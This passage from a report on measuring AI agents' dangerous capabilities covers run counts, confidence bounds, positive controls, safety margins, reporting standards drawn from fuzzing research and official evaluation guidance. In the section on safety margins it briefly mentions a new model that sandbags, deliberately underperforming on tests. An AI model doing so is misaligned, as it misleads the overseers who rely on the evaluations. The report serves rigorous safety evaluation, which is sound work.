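The same problem arises when a developer repeats an evaluation under different conditions and publishes the highest score. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, as saying that developers can do this quickly and that it helps their marketing. The article suggests that this may explain Astra's improved scores but does not establish it. Honest corrections also change published scores. OpenAI later revised Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original test. Outsiders can distinguish corrections from selective reporting only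 if the developer publishes every version and the reason for each change.

### Controls and transcripts

Böhme and colleagues point out that a fuzzer that doesn't work at all would also find no bugs. A positive control guards against this by testing whether the set-up can detect a success when there should be one. Magma is such a control for fuzzers. Its creators put 138 known bugs back into nine programs. In *How to Compare Fuzzers*, Görz and colleagues (2022) favour planting artificial bugs, arguing that a test that misses these will miss real ones too.

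For an agent, the control can be a related task that other evaluators' agents already solve with the same model. Suppose those agents succeed on 30% of runs and the new set-up fails 20 times in a row. An equally good set-up would have a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of doing that, so the evaluator should repair the new one before starting the 300 runs. The control has to be nearly as hard as the dangerous task, because an agent with a weak prompt may still solve an easy task.

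Transcripts can show why an agent failed. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, testers from the UK, the EU and Australia checked whether agents gave up, tried only one approach, invented information or called their tools incorrectly. Such problems suggest that the agent might succeed with a better scaffold.

Wei and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 30 rounds on a harder set of 200 tasks, and the average number of failures from running out of rounds fell from 131 to 73. But failures from output that the scaffold couldn't read rose from 14 to 61, and the total hardly changed. Someone who saw only the totals, and not the causes of failure, might have concluded that the model had reached its limit, when many of the runs were failing for a reason that a better scaffold could fix.

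Reading every transcript is rarely necessary. If a fault affects 10% of runs, a random sample of 30 transcripts will include at least one affected run 96% of the time, though the reader still has to recognise the fault.

These checks apply to one version of an agent, so the evaluator has to repeat them for each new checkpoint and whenever a better scaffold appears.

### Safety margins and the charge of guesswork

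Because some errors will escape every check, an evaluator can add a safety margin. Suppose a success rate of 5% would require stronger safeguards, and the evaluator believes attackers might achieve up to five times the measured rate. The upper bound on the measured rate then has to be below 1%, which takes 299 runs without a success, compared with 59 if there were no margin. If the factor is 50, it takes 2,995 runs, and the money would be better spent on elicitation.

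The evidence partly supports the objection that the factor is guesswork. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, prompt refinement improved on plain repetition by less than 2 percentage points after ten tries. A new adapter, by contrast, added 36 points to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Expert judgement also determines other parts of the process. OpenAI says that setting a threshold for three of its new biology tests was difficult and that it relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

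Leaving out the margin is also a guess, because it assumes that attackers will do no better than the evaluator. That is hard to believe for a model that many people will try to misuse for months. A stated margin at least gives critics a number to dispute.

Evaluators can also make the guess more disciplined by specifying the attacker's resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits one developer for tying its elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers, but asks for more detail about those resources, including the computing power used for further training. An evaluator who matches the resources of such an attacker needs a smaller margin.

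Another way to set the margin is to use past errors. For each earlier model, the evaluator divides the best success rate anyone later achieved on a task by the rate in the original evaluation. The largest of these ratios can serve as the margin. If there are 19 past ratios, and the next model's ratio is as likely as any of them to be the largest of the 20, there is a 95% chance that it will not exceed the margin. With only five past ratios, the chance is 83%. The method fails for tasks on which the original evaluation recorded no successes, because the ratio is undefined, and it offers little protection against a new model that sandbags when earlier ones did not.

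## What to report and how to judge a report

Readers can check a claim about an agent only if the evaluator publishes enough detail about the runs behind it. Klees and colleagues published reporting guidelines for fuzzing research in 2018, and a later survey measured how many researchers followed them.

### Guidelines that many researchers ignored

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 289 fuzzing papers published at seven leading security and software engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023, then read a random sample of 150 in detail. Of those 150, 63% used no statistical test, 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, and 55% had at least one experiment with fewer than ten runs. Half did not report which starting inputs the fuzzers used.

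Only nine of the 150 papers date from 2018, so nearly all the researchers had time to read the guidelines. Klees and colleagues had found that 17 of 32 earlier papers (53%) omitted the number of runs, compared with 21 of 150 (14%) in the later survey. The comparison is rough because the two teams selected papers differently, but it suggests that the advice taught researchers to state how many runs they made, although they often still made too few and did not analyse them.

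Many fuzzing papers also cite CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of security flaws, as proof that a fuzzer works on real software. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs from 35 randomly chosen papers. Software maintainers had fixed or acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%, another 11% were invalid, and the details of the remaining 26% were not yet public. Among the CVEs with public details, maintainers had therefore fixed or acknowledged 58%. One paper had six CVEs for a single bug that the maintainers never acknowledged. A developer who announces how many new flaws an agent found should also say how many the maintainers confirmed.

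Schloegel and colleagues then tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm their claims. They had picked papers whose evaluations caught their attention, so the failures don't show how common such problems are, but they do show what causes them:

- DARWIN, whose paper had won an award, reportedly reached the most code on 15 of 19 programs. In the new tests it had a clear lead on 4 of 18, and a version that made its main choices at random did about as well.
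- FuzzJIT reportedly reached up to 33% more code than a rival. In the new tests it reached 2% to 12% less, perhaps because the original comparison used an outdated version of the rival.
- FishFuzz's lead over a rival on one program shrank from 8.4% to 1.7% when Schloegel and colleagues replaced a measuring tool that favoured it.
- MemLock found the crashes its paper claimed on one program only under an artificially low memory limit, which the paper did not mention.

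Five of the eight papers had earned a badge from conference reviewers who examined their code, although one badge certified only that the code was available. Checking that code exists and runs does not confirm the results.

Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, or a number from a power analysis, along with statistical tests, effect sizes and intervals. Ten runs may be enough to compare two fuzzers that differ greatly, but they are too few to support a claim that an agent cannot do something. Schloegel and colleagues also ask researchers to publish their code and specify exact versions, hardware, time limits and starting inputs. They suggest that conferences could eventually make the review of code and data mandatory, so that it would not depend on researchers' goodwill.

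### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on AI evaluations is newer than the fuzzing guidelines, and most of it is also voluntary. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's practices as preliminary and voluntary. In February NIST published AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for benchmarks. In July NAAIMES, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026), which contains non-binding advice for outside evaluators.

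The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force. According to NAAIMES, it requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is correct for the test itself), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (others get the same result when they repeat the work). Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law.

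NAAIMES advises evaluators to try each item several times, weigh the number of trials against their budget and record it, but sets no minimum. The NIST draft similarly treats the number of trials as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who run each task five times argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because two agents with the same average can behave very differently. A user can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks, but not around one that fails different tasks each time. Five runs per task can reveal this difference across a suite, but they are too few for a single dangerous task, since five failures still leave an upper bound of 45% on the agent's success rate.

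The guidance is largely consistent on uncertainty. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the NIST draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims broader than the test. Canada's AI Safety Institute wants confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. Its advice, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the ministry ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

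NIST's *New Report*, which summarises AI 800-3, asks evaluators to say whether a score describes only the questions in a benchmark or all questions of that kind. In tests with 22 models, confidence intervals based on the simple standard error were valid for the broader claim but wider than necessary for the benchmark alone. NIST also tried a regression model that estimates how hard each question is. It gave narrower intervals for the broader claim but required extra assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose.

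NAAIMES gives the most detailed advice on elicitation. It says evaluators should record every setting they tried and discarded, the reasoning effort they allowed, and how they combined repeated trials, for example with pass@k. They should explore with two to five items, then, as a rule of thumb, use about 70% to 80% of the rest to tune prompts and settings and keep 20% to 30% for the final measurement. With 96 tasks, this split could leave only 19 for the final measurement, with a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so small suites may need a different split.

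NAAIMES formally excludes agents from its guidance, although it says that many of the practices apply to them. Its members plan to give agents particular attention in later guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Until then, evaluators of dangerous capabilities have to decide for themselves what to report about run budgets and scaffolds.

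### A minimum report

Each item below lets a reader detect an error that the other items would not reveal.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
| --- | --- |
| The exact claim | "Can" may mean one success, a stated success rate, or success within some number of tries, and each needs different evidence. |
| Agent version and scaffold | A new checkpoint, prompt or tool makes a different agent, whose success rate may differ. |
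| Tasks and how the evaluator chose them | Tasks that are easy to build and grade may not resemble the feared harm. |
| Runs planned, completed and discarded | Dropping three failures turns 3 of 10 (30%) into 3 of 7 (43%). |
| Successes on each task | An average of 10% may mean some success on every task, or complete success on a tenth of them. |
| Run budget and total spend | Failure with $10 a run is weak evidence about $1,000 a run, and the total is needed for the cost per success. |
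| k and the estimator | From 3 successes in 10 runs, one formula gives a pass@5 of 92% and another gives 83%. |
| Interval and method | After ten successes in ten runs, the normal approximation implies certainty, while the exact interval starts at 69%. |
| Stopping rule | An evaluator who stops at the first success tends to overstate the success rate. |
| Elicitation effort | Too little effort hides abilities, and the best result from many scaffolds is partly luck. |
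| Known systematic errors | More runs do not correct a broken task or a lenient grader. |

ISED also lists conflicts of interest among the things to report, which matter most when developers test their own models. The simplest way to provide most of the numbers is a file with one row per run, giving the task, result, tokens used, cost and reason the run ended. Readers can then recalculate the rates and intervals.

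The planned number of runs and the stopping rule are credible only if the evaluator wrote them down before testing. NAAIMES describes such preregistration as best practice. An evaluator who can't publish the plan in advance can send it to an outside body before the first run.

### Two sound statements and their faulty versions

The agents and results in these examples are invented. The first statement claims that an agent can do a task:

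> Agent A (model version 7.2, scaffold 2.1) took control of test network N in 9 of 40 runs, a success rate of 22.5% (95% Clopper–Pearson interval: 11% to 38%). We fixed the number of runs in advance, completed every run and discarded none. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. The 40 runs cost $3,600, or $400 per success. We chose the scaffold from six candidates by testing them on other networks. Two reviewers read the transcripts of all nine successes and found no leaked answers. Network N has no active defenders, so these results do not show how the agent would perform against a network that has them.

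A faulty summary of the same data would be:

> Agent A can break into company networks, with a success rate of 95%.

The 95% is the agent's estimated pass@10, and its success rate on a single run is less than a quarter of that. The estimate should be reported with its interval, 68% to 99%. "Company networks" includes guarded networks and many other designs, but the evaluator tested only one network, which was unguarded. Readers need the number of runs to judge how precise the figure is, and the cost of the runs to judge whether an attacker could afford a success.

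The second statement reports that an agent was not shown able to do a task:

> We did not show that Agent B can write a working exploit for browser C. It failed in all 300 planned runs, so the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1.0% for a run limited to $50. For someone with 20 independent tries, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success is 18%. The runs cost $12,600. A server fault stopped six other runs before the agent's first action, and we replaced them. We tried eight scaffolds on other browser flaws and chose the one that did best. The agent used it to exploit an older version of browser C in 14 of 20 runs. We tested a version of the model that does not refuse such requests. We did not test larger budgets or attackers who learn from failed runs.

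The faulty version is shorter and sounds more certain:

> Agent B cannot exploit modern browsers. It failed every test, so we are 99% sure that it is safe to release.

The 1% upper bound limits how often a single run succeeds. The "99% sure" comes from misreading it as a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. The summary also extends a result for one browser to all of them, and it doesn't give the number of runs, so "every test" could mean three or three thousand. The sound version also includes the 14 successes on the older browser, which serve as a positive control.

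### What a bare count supports

Often a reader has only a published count, such as "3 of 10". These steps give a rough idea of what it supports:

1. Find out what the evaluator counted. "9 of 10" may mean nine successful runs at one task, nine tasks solved in one run each, or nine tasks solved at least once in many runs. Only the first is a success rate for a single task.
2. Look for the number of runs. Without it, a verified success shows only that the agent has done the task at least once, and a failure puts no useful limit on the success rate.
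3. Calculate a range. If all n runs failed, the upper bound is about 3/n. If all n succeeded, the lower bound is about 1 − 3/n. For anything in between, add two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, so that r = (c + 2)/(n + 4), and take r ± 2√(r(1 − r)/(n + 4)). For 3 of 10 this gives 10% to 61%, very close to the Wilson interval.
4. Allow for repeated tries. After n failures, the upper bound for an attacker with k tries is about 3k/n if k is much smaller than n. If k is as large as n, the failures cannot exclude even a 95% chance of success.
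5. Compare the range with the success rate that would change the decision. If that rate lies inside the range, the count does not settle the question.
6. Consider which way the missing details could shift the count. Stopping at the first success, picking the best scaffold afterwards or accepting cheating would make it too high. Refusals, broken tools or a small budget would make it too low.

Some published results cannot support a claim that a model is unable to do a task, because they omit the number of runs. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, but Irregular does not give the number of runs.

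### Cost, secrecy and speed

Developers have good reason to resist some of these demands, because long runs are expensive. At $85 each, the 299 failed runs needed to put an upper bound of 1% on an agent's success rate cost about $25,000. Testing in stages reduces this cost. France's evaluation institute, whose advice UK AISI summarises, recommends first working out which results would change the decision, then starting with lightweight tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

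For example, an evaluator could plan ten runs, then continue to 59 and finally to 299, stopping at the first verified success. This takes about ten runs on average and costs about $850 if the agent's true success rate is 10%, or about 95 runs and about $8,100 if it is 1%. The evaluator pays for all 299 runs only if the agent keeps failing, which is when the developer wants to claim that the agent was not shown to be able to do the task. The upper bound remains valid with this stopping rule because the evaluator reports it only if every run so far has failed. After a success, the evaluator needs a fresh batch of runs to estimate the success rate.

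Statistical models can also make estimates from a few runs more accurate. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) used ten trials per task to forecast the chance of succeeding 60 times in a row. It estimated a shared distribution of success rates across tasks instead of converting each task's observed rate, which cut the average error from 12.0 to 4.9 percentage points. But on two of the three datasets, the simple conversion was better when the forecast covered no more trials than the evaluator had run. Like other hierarchical models, this one is better for estimating suite averages than for supporting claims about a single attack.

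Some claims will remain too expensive to support, such as ruling out a success rate of one in a thousand, and an evaluator without the money has to make a weaker claim. Every evaluator should still report the number of runs, since writing "no successes in 10 runs, upper bound 26%" adds no expense.

Secrecy is a stronger objection, because a detailed description of a dangerous task can help an attacker. In February 2026 the government network still listed what to share as an unsettled question, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. ISED proposes different levels of detail for different audiences. The public would get enough to understand the result. Governments and trusted outside evaluators could see sensitive material under controls, and the developer would get the full findings, including vulnerabilities. Evaluators would withhold dangerous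 questions, methods for getting around safeguards, and many test items, since later models might train on them. They could instead publish how they built and checked the tasks, perhaps with harmless examples.

Most of the minimum report can be public under this scheme. The number of runs, the interval and the stopping rule are of almost no help to an attacker. But criminals could use the cost per success to work out which model is worth paying for, so a developer might reasonably give that figure to a regulator first.

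Disclosure to a regulator replaces public checking only if the regulator does some checking. The badges on the fuzzing papers show that a light review can guarantee little. An outside evaluator should therefore repeat some of the runs with their own prompts and tools, which may succeed where the developer's failed.

A developer that can't wait for hundreds of runs in sequence can run many copies of the agent at once. With enough machines, 59 parallel runs take only as long as the slowest one. The developer can also act on a bound before it has a good estimate. Suppose it has decided that a success rate above 5% calls for stronger safeguards. After 20 failures in 20 runs, the upper bound on the success rate is still 14%, so the developer applies the safeguards and keeps testing. If the agent fails all of its first 59 runs, the bound falls below 5% and the developer can lift the safeguards.

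OpenAI followed the same logic when it restricted Astra before finishing its tests. This approach temporarily restricts harmless models too, but the developer can shorten the delay by paying for faster testing. A more serious drawback is that developers have an incentive to collect 59 quick failures with a poor scaffold. The failures should count towards lifting safeguards only if the same set-up succeeds on a control task of similar difficulty and an outside evaluator has examined the elicitation.
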